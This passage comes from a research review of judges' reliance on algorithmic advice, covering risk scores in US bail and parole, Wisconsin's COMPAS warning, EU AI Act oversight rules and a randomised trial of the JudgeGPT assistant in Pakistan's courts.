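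Berk replies that the estimates of changed decisions come from the months when the forecasts were new, and that members may have used them more later. That is possible, but the design can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of anything else that changed around the same time. A reviewer of the journal version suggested one such change, the introduction of a package of criminal justice reforms called the Justice Reinvestment Initiative. The result also depends on assuming a straight-line trend. When Berk allowed the line to bend, the estimates stayed similar but became much less certain. Berk and Fink found no statistically significant change in any of the three other groups of prisoners they studied, and the estimates for people who had already failed on parole pointed towards more arrests.

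The parole board had a forecast directly relevant to its decisions and trusted the model's accuracy, but its decisions changed little at first. So removing the obstacles that Pruss describes may not be enough to change decisions if a tool mostly provides information that decision-makers already have.

### Scores as shortcuts and as cover

In many bail courts, staff present the score at the hearing, so judges can't easily overlook it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four large urban US courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. He also observed the Midwestern court for 50 hours.

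Judges relied on scores most when they were short of time and information. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges received the papers only as the case began. One judge, referred to as Brown, normally looked for the reasons behind a high score but found scores most useful when he had no time to read the file. Another, Williams, doubted the accuracy of the interviews behind the scores but used very high and very low ones as a starting point. Williams's approach fits the evidence from New York that statistical predictions could help judges most at the extremes.

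Judges also decided whether a score counted based on their own views of the charge. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old found with 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, because it reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who was accused of using a high-capacity gun magazine. She interrupted his lawyer, who was citing the score, to announce her decision.

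Judges feared seeing a released defendant in the news, and in two of the courts they faced re-election. Most hearings that Esthappan observed opened with a set statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges ruled "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case. He concludes that judges invoked scores to justify harsh decisions and ignored them when they didn't help.

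There is good evidence that judges use scores selectively, but less evidence that they do so to be harsh. Judge Garcia disregarded one score to be lenient and another to be strict. The clearest example of a judge using a score to deflect blame is Judge Hall, who cited it when he intended to set bond for a defendant the victim wanted locked up. That is a lenient use, and it fits Albright's suggestion that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for a release. Esthappan acknowledges that interviews can't measure how scores affect release, and he suggests analysing court transcripts.

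Differences between the courts also support Pruss's emphasis on organizations. Judges in the Southern court hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they were more sceptical of them than judges elsewhere were.

### Officers who change the advice first

Those pretrial officers also have a good deal of discretion. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's bail tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, requires an interview in jail. Some pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. A public defender told Riley that courts then held the missing score against the defendant.

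Officers also scored the same facts differently. One counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague in the same office required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described going back to borderline cases, changing the answers about work or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answer.

Virginia's officers can replace the formula's recommendation with their own. State guidelines limit this to 15% of cases, but some officers get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and writing remarks that contradict it. Some officers recommended detention for homeless drug users because they feared an overdose, and others did so for people accused of rape or child abuse because they feared being blamed. One preferred to advise against release and "let the judge override me". If the judge also wants to avoid blame and defers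 to the officer, the defendant stays in jail even if neither of them thinks it necessary.

This complicates every statistic on judges' overrides. Suppose the formula recommends release for 100 people, officers change 15 of those recommendations to detention, and the judge follows the officers every time. Her decisions would then match the formula's recommendations in 85% of cases, even though she followed all the advice she was given. If the officers had instead changed the answers about work or drugs, the formula itself would have recommended detention for those 15 people, and the court's records would show that she agreed with both the formula and the officers in every case.

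Riley classifies such interventions by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break a rule. Her interviews don't show how common each type is. Kentucky limits the variation by calculating scores in state-run call centres, but its officers still write reports on defendants, which can lead a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### Intuition first, score second

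DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, are more hopeful about what a score can do. They borrow their model from the legal scholar Chris Guthrie and colleagues, who argued that judges, like everyone else, usually decide by quick intuition and should check it with slower reasoning. "Override" here means that the judge's deliberation corrects the intuition, not that the judge rejects the recommendation. A surprising score could prompt that deliberation. For example, a judge about to jail a man accused of burglary might see that he scored as low risk, ask why, and release him.

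DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. They used the model to interpret the interviews but did not test it. Much of what the judges said suggests that they rarely took the second look. Those who most liked the tool tended to use it to confirm decisions they had already made. They recommended it for younger and less experienced colleagues, as some of Pennsylvania's judges did. Others wanted to know the story behind the case and thought the score left out too much of it, especially in domestic violence cases, where they wanted the victim's statement and the police report.

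When judges use a score only to confirm their own judgment, their rulings can often match the recommendation even though it has almost no influence on them. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often ruled in line with the recommendations.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a judge jails someone with a low score, she may have missed the score, doubted it, feared bad press or followed an officer's note. The court's records show the same override in each case. All four explanations can be true of one courthouse, or of one judge on different days. But they predict different patterns, so a court with the right data could test them.

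| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss the advice, or it concerns a choice they have already settled | Uptake rises when the court changes the form or the question, even among sceptics | Records of who opened the advice, and a trial of two formats |
| Judges distrust the formula | Uptake is lowest among judges who doubted it beforehand, and rises when they see good local results | A survey before launch, linked to each judge's later rulings |
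| Judges lack time | Uptake is higher on crowded days | The number and length of hearings in each session |
| Judges fear blame | Before elections or after bad publicity, judges follow advice to detain more often and advice to release less often | Dates of elections and news reports, linked to rulings |
| Officers reshape the advice | Judges side with officers when officers and the formula disagree | The original answers, the formula's result and the officer's advice, stored separately |

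Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's election study already supports part of the prediction about blame. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were more likely to follow advice to detain defendants.

Transcripts would show whether judges cite scores more often for harsh decisions than for lenient ones, if researchers also count the hearings where nobody mentions the score. They wouldn't show whether the score influenced the decision or only helped to justify it. To find out, a court would need to withhold scores at random, as Dane County did, and record what judges say. If judges often cite the score when they have it but rule the same way without it, they are using it mainly as a justification.

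A court could test whether scores correct judges' intuition by asking judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. Writing down a decision may make a judge reluctant to change it, so the court should ask for provisional decisions in only a random half of cases and check whether final decisions differ between the two halves.

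## Warnings and oversight duties: Wisconsin and the European Union

Courts and lawmakers have written rules for judges who receive algorithmic advice, usually without knowing whether those judges follow it too often or too rarely. Wisconsin attaches a written warning to the algorithm's score. The European Union will require trained overseers, automatic logs and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. A common reason for such rules is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly.

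### A challenge to a secret formula

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, Judge Scott Horne received a report that included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. All were high. Horne cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

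Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He couldn't check their accuracy, because the company that sells COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. He said his sentence wasn't individualized, because the scores described groups of similar people. He also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected these arguments without a dissent. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records behind his scores, that Horne had weighed other facts about him, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. Horne had also said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but nobody could check his own estimate of how much the scores had influenced him.

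The ruling limits how judges may use a score. They may use it to help decide whether a low-risk person can avoid prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who finds that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has often largely decided on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though a court's records would not show which a judge had done.

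Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning, which makes five points:

- The formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs each factor.
- The scores come from group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
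- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, rather than for sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis*, doubted that the warning would make judges more sceptical. The warning doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are, and judges rarely have the information to work that out. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron as saying that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". In her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how they had reasoned about the tool. She noted that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers.

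### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warning on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. For each case, participants estimated the chance of reoffending, said how confident they were and decided whether to grant bail. In most versions of the experiment, they decided once before seeing a computer's prediction and again afterwards.

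The warning changed participants' estimates and their confidence but not their bail decisions. It also didn't help them identify the defendants who reoffended in the next two years. A Max Planck Law summary with the same title lists the results of the researchers' variations on the experiment.

| Variation | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| Warning in plainer language | Essentially none |
| Participants also learn that the predictions are not very accurate | Essentially none |
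| No first decision before seeing the prediction | None |
| More defendants who committed violent crimes | Essentially none |
| Feedback, and a reward for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The last row is the most worrying for Wisconsin, because when the warnings were strong enough to change decisions, people discarded the better advice.

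An earlier experiment suggests that people relied little on such predictions to begin with. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave 103 people short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, saw a program's prediction and answered again. The researchers built the program themselves because the way COMPAS calculates its scores isn't public. They told participants that the program was right for 68% of defendants, which is close to COMPAS's accuracy.

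Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. They switched to the program's answer 340 times and away from it 50 times. Their agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, an uptake of 5.6 percentage points. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, although they would have reached 68% by copying the program every time.

These figures help to explain how a warning could backfire. They imply that when a participant and the program first disagreed, the program was right about 64% of the time, so someone who becomes warier of all its predictions will reject more good advice than bad. A warning would need to help people tell which predictions are wrong, but the five Wisconsin points apply equally to every defendant.

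Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, mostly because participants disagreed with such predictions more often and so had more answers to change. Among answers that first conflicted with the program, a net 26% changed to match it when it predicted a new crime, compared with 18% when it predicted no new crime.

In two follow-up studies, the researchers tried to make people more responsive. Paying participants to follow the advice made a clear difference, but paying them for correct predictions did not, nor did telling them after every case what the defendant had actually done. Each version had only 20 participants, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result fits Albright's idea that Kentucky's judges responded to a change in their own incentives.

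Green and Chen's 2019 experiments also found that advice from an algorithm helped people predict better, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. In response to the advice, they raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested a system that gives advice only when the advice is predicted to improve the person's decision. In a large experiment, people decided better with this selective advice than with advice in every case.

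### Can jurors stand in for judges?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople instead of judges. They argue that judges would differ in their experience with such tools and in their local attitudes to jailing people, which could distort the comparison. But random assignment deals with such differences among judges just as it does among laypeople, provided enough judges take part, and the practical difficulty is recruiting that many.

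Laypeople in these studies face a much simpler task than judges do. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that participants usually only make predictions, while experts make decisions. Participants also read a few lines of text instead of hearing from two lawyers, and they don't risk being in the news if a released defendant kills someone.

Even so, the laboratory results on uptake look realistic. The 5.6 points match the figure from the first year of bail hearings in the Dane County trial, and Utah's judges moved by about six points. The exact match must be partly luck, because the laboratory study compared each person's answers before and after the advice, while the Dane County trial compared different hearings.

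The results on warnings are harder to apply to judges. A judge who ignores a warning required by the state's highest court risks being reversed on appeal, so judges may take it more seriously than participants did. But a judge sees the same five points in report after report and may soon stop reading them. The best test would leave the warning out of a random half of real reports. Wisconsin's courts can't do that because the ruling requires the warning in every report, but they could compare different wordings.

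### What the European Union counts as high risk

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, these include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The preamble exempts systems used only for supporting administrative tasks that don't affect decisions in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or helping staff communicate.

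A system used in one of the listed areas can also avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists them: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people can't use any of these exemptions. The table shows how the rules would probably apply in a court.

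| Use | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Suggesting how a statute applies to the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Scoring a defendant's chance of reoffending | High-risk, because it profiles a person, and possibly banned |
| Sorting incoming files by type | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Removing names from a judgment before publication | Exempt as ancillary |

The possible ban comes from a separate rule. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists individual crime prediction among nine prohibited practices, but the Act itself bans only predictions based solely on profiling or on a person's traits. An American-style risk score is a form of profiling, but a judge who reads it also considers other facts, so it's unclear whether the ban would apply.

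Many American tools might not count as AI under the Act. Its definition covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The random forest used by Pennsylvania's parole board would presumably count as AI. New York's points-based Release Assessment might not, although it has the same role in a judge's decision.

### Oversight, logs and rights

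Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or stop it. The Act also says they should remain aware of automation bias. The court, as the user, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When the system advises on a ruling, that person would usually be the judge.

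Laboratory testing of the Wisconsin warning showed that awareness of a problem doesn't necessarily change decisions. Suppliers can comply by following official technical standards, which could require a test of what users actually do. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management.

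High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and courts must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including who checked the results. It has no such list for court tools, so a log could show that the system produced a recommendation but not whether the judge read it or what she decided.

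Before first using a high-risk system, a court must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The court has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then reports the results to a supervisory authority. The assessment could make a court think about over-reliance in advance, but it is a forecast, and the court has to update it only when it considers that the facts have changed.

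None of these high-risk duties applies to courts yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes the administration of justice. The ban on certain crime predictions has already applied since February 2025.

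Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system introduced before the new date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply even without such a change, and the 2024 text gave them until August 2030.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains.

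### Too much reliance or too little?

Field evidence so far gives little support to the fear that judges will defer to algorithmic recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and in Dane County the judge rejected nearly half of those for cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

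Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias, though. A judge who rejects half the advice may still accept the other half without checking it. She may also defer most when she is most rushed, as Esthappan's interviews suggest. These studies also don't show how judges would respond to a system that writes fluent legal arguments, which may be harder to dismiss than a number.

Whether judges should rely less on algorithmic advice depends on how it compares with their own decisions. Angelova and colleagues estimated that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a warning that reduced reliance on the algorithm there could have led to more misconduct. In Dane County, following every recommendation would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, so a warning might have helped.

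A court therefore has to measure how its own judges use the recommendations, which neither Wisconsin nor the European Union explicitly requires. Wisconsin's warning that risk tools need constant monitoring refers to checking their predictions. Judges there give written reasons for individual sentences, but nobody has to compare those reasons across cases. In the European Union, suppliers must monitor how well their systems perform, and courts must monitor how the systems operate and report serious problems. A court could do all of this without noticing that some of its judges follow every recommendation and others never read them.

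The European logs could still become the most useful part of either regime. If a court recorded when each judge opened the advice and linked this to the ruling, it could calculate each judge's agreement rate. To measure uptake, it would also need comparable cases without the advice. It would have to keep the records for much longer than six months, since the researchers in Dane County followed defendants' behavior for two years.

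## Pakistan: a randomised trial of a language-model assistant

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for trial judges in Pakistan. Unlike risk tools, which give judges a score or advise a decision, it answers whatever the judge asks, in civil as well as criminal cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built it with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and tested it in a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in 118 district courts, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They found that judges used it much more when they also had training in it, and they estimate that it helped courts close more cases. The evidence is fairly good on use but weak on closed cases.

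Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. The judges in the trial had little help with research or drafting. Each decided about 115 cases a month, so a tool that saved a few minutes per case could free up several hours of a judge's time each month.

### How JudgeGPT answers a question

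One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a new family suit. To answer a question like this, the software picks search terms and looks for them in a library of 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes, split into passages of several hundred words. It ranks the passages by how well their words match the search, then sends the ten best to a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, along with the question and hidden instructions to cite only cases it has been given. The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

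This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to reduce hallucinations, such as citations of rulings that don't exist, and it makes them easier to catch. But a keyword search can miss a relevant ruling that uses different words, and the model can misread a ruling it finds. In Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Ash argues that fixing hallucinations requires a tool that searches and checks sources, not just a more intelligent model. The article also notes that the researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

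An assistant is harder to evaluate than a score. A court can compare a release recommendation with the judge's ruling, and later with what the defendant did. But a judge can't agree with or override an explanation of family procedure in the same sense, so there is no agreement rate, and no later event shows whether a summary was fair. Uptake in this trial therefore mostly means use of the tool, and it is harder to determine whether its answers changed any rulings.

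### Who got access and training

The judges volunteered, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random, within limits set by the academy's timetable.

| Judges | Course dates | JudgeGPT account | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | March–April 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 492 | September–October 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 218 | February–April 2025 | Yes | Targeted |
| 180 | February–April 2025 | Yes | Generic |
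| 182 | February–April 2025 | No | Generic |

Both courses had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered law and technology more broadly, including the limits and biases of AI, but didn't teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Every group had the same lecturer and the chance to earn a certificate, so the main difference for the control group was that it had no JudgeGPT account.

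The academy asked for most judges to get the targeted course because demand was high. That left only 362 judges in the two comparison groups. Of these, 95 judges with generic training and an account answered the follow-up survey (a 53% response rate), as did 105 in the control group (58%). In the targeted group, 870 judges answered (73%).

The group sizes also raise a question about how far the courses were assigned at random. AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the plan the researchers filed in advance, describes 980 volunteers in two batches. The second batch had 492 judges, which leaves 488 for the first. The first two groups in the final study are almost exactly the same sizes as these batches, and both got targeted training. If they are the same judges, then all the generic-course and control judges came from the 580 people in the last round, and the earlier volunteers could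 not have been assigned to a comparison group. Mehmood and colleagues report that the groups had similar characteristics at the start, which reduces the concern, but the earliest volunteers may still have been keener.

### How much did training raise use?

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training in the tool had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges with only the generic course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

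Some of this use was for coursework, because the targeted course had five assignments that required judges to use AI and the generic course had none. But the gap between the two groups kept widening long after the three-week course ended, so the assignments can't fully explain it.

Timing may matter more, because most judges with targeted training got their accounts in 2024, while those with generic training got theirs in 2025, when they had more and better chatbots to choose from. The fairest comparison uses only judges who joined in the last round, but Mehmood and colleagues report only survey answers for it, not logins. Among these judges, targeted training raised the share who said they often used AI by about eight percentage points, and access with generic training raised it by about seven, though neither increase is clearly different from zero.

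The survey question covered any AI system, so the answers are weak evidence about JudgeGPT itself. Among all respondents, 55% of control judges said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week in their judicial work, and targeted training raised this by about 13 points. Because many control judges used AI, the trial compares a specialised assistant with whatever chatbots judges found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

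Some control judges may have had JudgeGPT when they answered the survey. The number of accounts rose by 183 in June 2025, and the paper's totals add up only if the 182 control judges were among the new users. The researchers sent the survey about three months after each course, so the control group would have received it around July. If these judges already had accounts, the survey would understate the effects of access.

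Training very probably increased use of JudgeGPT, but the fourfold estimate is less certain because the groups did not all start at the same time. The trial still provides better evidence on training than exists for the American tools, because nobody tested how a proper course would have affected judges in Virginia or Pennsylvania.

### Which judges used it more

Among judges who logged in at least once, targeted training led to more extra logins for those under 43 (about 89) than for older judges (71). The increase was also larger in Sindh (103) and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (91) than in Punjab (67), the province with the most judges in the sample. The estimates for smaller regions were even higher but were based on few judges. Civil and criminal judges showed almost the same increase, about 83 logins each.

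Judges who already knew AI tools appear to have used JudgeGPT about twice as much as those who didn't. But the published comparison seems to include no control judges with prior knowledge of AI, so this result is unreliable.

Use then declined, just as the effects of the advice had declined in Kentucky and Virginia. In March 2025, 692 people used JudgeGPT at least once. In May 2026, only 234 did, although there were 1,531 accounts. Some judges may have lost interest in AI, while others may have switched to newer chatbots far more capable than the GPT-4 family. The platform's records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't cover judges' use of other websites.

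### What judges asked for

JudgeGPT's chat logs record what judges asked it to do, so unlike surveys, they don't depend on judges' own accounts. A language model sorted the conversations by task. The table gives each task's share of a judge's conversations, averaged across the 805 judges in the analysis.

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
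| Drafting new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or rulings | 12% |
| Advising how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4% |
| Translation, critique, personal use and other | 5% |

Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from general legal questions, as the course had recommended. A judge can check a grammar correction or a summary against the original text to see whether the meaning has changed. If she asks what the law says, she may need to do the research herself to know whether the answer is right or leaves out an important ruling. Teaching judges which tasks are easy to check may therefore be more useful than a general warning, which didn't help people recognise bad advice in the experiments on Wisconsin's wording. However, the logs don't show whether the shift reduced errors, and some of the shift may again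 have come from homework.

The researchers also classified conversations by how much of the thinking judges handed over to the tool. In more than half, the judge only wanted information, but in roughly one in five, the judge gave the tool a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the outcome, supplying the reasons or writing an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what should happen.

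These figures don't show whether judges adopted JudgeGPT's answers, because the model that sorted the conversations saw only the judges' prompts. A judge who asks who should win may already have decided and want to test her view, or she may copy the answer into her ruling. Researchers would have to compare the answer with the final ruling to tell which happened. The 2024 registration included a plan to match rulings with chatbot output, but the published analysis instead uses software that estimates how much of an opinion AI wrote.

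That software classified about 15% of the text in control judges' later opinions as AI-generated. The share was an estimated 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training and 28 points higher for those with generic training, though the second estimate is very imprecise. These results suggest that some rulings contained AI-generated text, including rulings by judges who had no JudgeGPT account.

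### From trained judges to closed cases

Mehmood and colleagues claim that JudgeGPT with targeted training led a typical district to close 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases for each district, not for each judge, so they couldn't compare judges with and without the tool. Instead, they compared districts by "exposure", the share of a district's judges who took the first targeted course in March 2024. They tested whether districts with higher exposure had a larger increase in closed cases in 2024, compared with the three previous years.

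Their model implies

extra cases closed = 9,239 × share of judges trained.

In the median district, 20% of judges had taken the course, and 0.20 × 9,239 is about 1,848. Dividing that by the 29,201 cases the average district closed each year gives the 6.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% range of about 1,610 to 2,080 cases. This narrow range covers only statistical noise, and the larger doubts are about the comparison itself.

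A random draw decided which volunteers took the first course, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random. Suppose two districts each have 20 judges. In one, 16 volunteer and the draw picks eight, so exposure is 40%. In the other, four volunteer and the draw picks two, so exposure is 10%. The draw picks half the volunteers in both districts, so the difference in exposure comes entirely from how many judges volunteered. A district with many keen judges may also have been adopting other reforms. The researchers controlled for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for the number of volunteers.

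Pakistan's courts were clearly changing in other ways that year, as closed cases rose nationally from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024, and closed criminal cases rose by more than 80%. The statistical model removes the average change across districts, but a large district can gain tens of thousands of closed cases when a small one gains hundreds. If the districts with the largest increases also had more trained judges, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of that growth.

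The estimate is also very large for each trained judge. In an average district with 20 judges, 9,239 extra cases means about 462 a year per trained judge, a third more than a judge's usual output. For all 487 judges in the first course, that would be about 225,000 extra cases. But all JudgeGPT users, including judges who joined in September, had only about 60,000 conversations between March and December 2024, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra closed cases on average. A judge might reuse one good template many times, or apply the course's lessons with another chatbot, but these explanations would have to account for a large number of the extra cases.

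Another version of the analysis, which uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, gives an even less believable result. Districts with any trained judges had about five on average, and this version implies that going from five to ten would add about 15,000 closed cases a year, or 3,000 for each additional trained judge. That is more than twice the total an average judge decides in a year. A chatbot can't plausibly have had that effect, so other differences between districts must account for much of the result, at least in this version. The estimate is also barely distinguishable from zero.

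The exposure figures may also contain an error. The paper's summary of its data lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which can't be more than one. If the main analysis used that value, multiplying the estimate by 0.20 wouldn't give the effect in a typical district.

Mehmood and colleagues checked their estimate in several ways. Exposure was not significantly related to districts' characteristics before the trial, districts with high and low exposure had followed similar trends, and the estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region. These checks make a fluke less likely, but they don't rule out a change in 2024 that affected districts differently. The registration also listed closed cases only as a secondary outcome, to be used if the data became available.

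JudgeGPT may well have helped judges close more cases, but another court shouldn't use the 6.3% figure for planning. Counting the cases each judge closed would be a much better test, because the trial randomised judges rather than districts.

### Quality without an outcome to check

Courts could close more cases by deciding them badly, so the researchers looked at appeals and the text of judges' opinions. The table gives their estimates for targeted training, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors. The first row assumes 20% exposure.

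| Outcome | Level for comparison | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 1,000 closed cases | 19.4 | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
| Later opinion preferred to earlier one | 42% | +17 points | −0.3 to +34 points |
| Statutes and rulings cited per opinion | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
| Bias against women, scored 0 to 3 | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias, scored 0 to 3 | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

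The appeals result gives no sign of a large drop in quality, but appeals are a poor measure of whether rulings were right. People may accept a wrong ruling because they can't afford to fight it, or appeal a correct one to gain time. The rate also depends on which cases a court closes. Suppose a district closes 1,000 cases and litigants appeal 19 of them. If it then closes another 63 abandoned cases that nobody appeals, the rate falls to about 18 per 1,000, although no ruling has improved. The data cover only appeals heard within the district courts and end in December 2024, so they miss appeals to the High Courts and any filed later. Reversals would be more informative, but they may take years.

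The opinions have a different weakness because judges chose which ones to submit as part of their courses. A judge who has just taken a course on writing with AI might submit a ruling that shows off what she learned, even if her other rulings haven't changed. The registered plan was for the academy to supply a random sample of 50 judgments for each judge before and after the training. The analysis of quality also covers only 259 judges.

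A version of GPT compared each judge's earlier and later opinions for clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in 42% of comparisons for control judges and about 59% for judges with targeted training. But in this small sample, a judge's assigned group only weakly predicted whether she used the tool, and a statistical test designed for such weak prediction doesn't rule out zero effect (p = 0.19).

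To check GPT's grading, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which came first. When neither side called a tie, GPT agreed with the lawyers 70.6% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT therefore agreed with the lawyers almost as often as they agreed with each other, but the lawyers disagreed often enough that any single comparison is uncertain.

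This check doesn't show whether GPT favours its own style. JudgeGPT can polish an opinion, and a related model may then rate that opinion higher for its style. GPT could agree with lawyers in 70% of all pairs and still rate AI-assisted opinions too highly. The researchers could test this by measuring agreement separately for pairs in which the later opinion contains much more AI text. Lawyers can also prefer a clear opinion that gets the law wrong, unless they research the point themselves.

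The number of citations deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Both groups with access to JudgeGPT cited about three fewer statutes and rulings per opinion than the control group, which averaged about seven. Each estimate is imprecise on its own, but the test that showed no clear effect on quality shows some effect on citations (p = 0.04). Fewer citations could mean tighter writing or thinner research. A second analysis with a different sample found no clear change, so the result justifies further study but doesn't establish harm.

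A language model produced the bias scores by checking the opinions for prejudiced wording. The scores show no clear change, though the range for bias against women includes an increase of more than 50%. They also measure only wording, so they would miss a judge who ruled against women more often without using prejudiced language.

No later event shows whether such a tool's answers were right, so the best test may be to check the parts that are simply right or wrong. A lawyer can check whether a cited ruling exists, whether the passage supports the claim and whether a higher court has since overturned the ruling. The platform received about 378,000 prompts between March 2024 and May 2026, so researchers could draw a random sample of answers and measure how many contain such errors. They could then count how many of the errors reached the judge's ruling, which would show how well judges check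 the tool.

### What it cost

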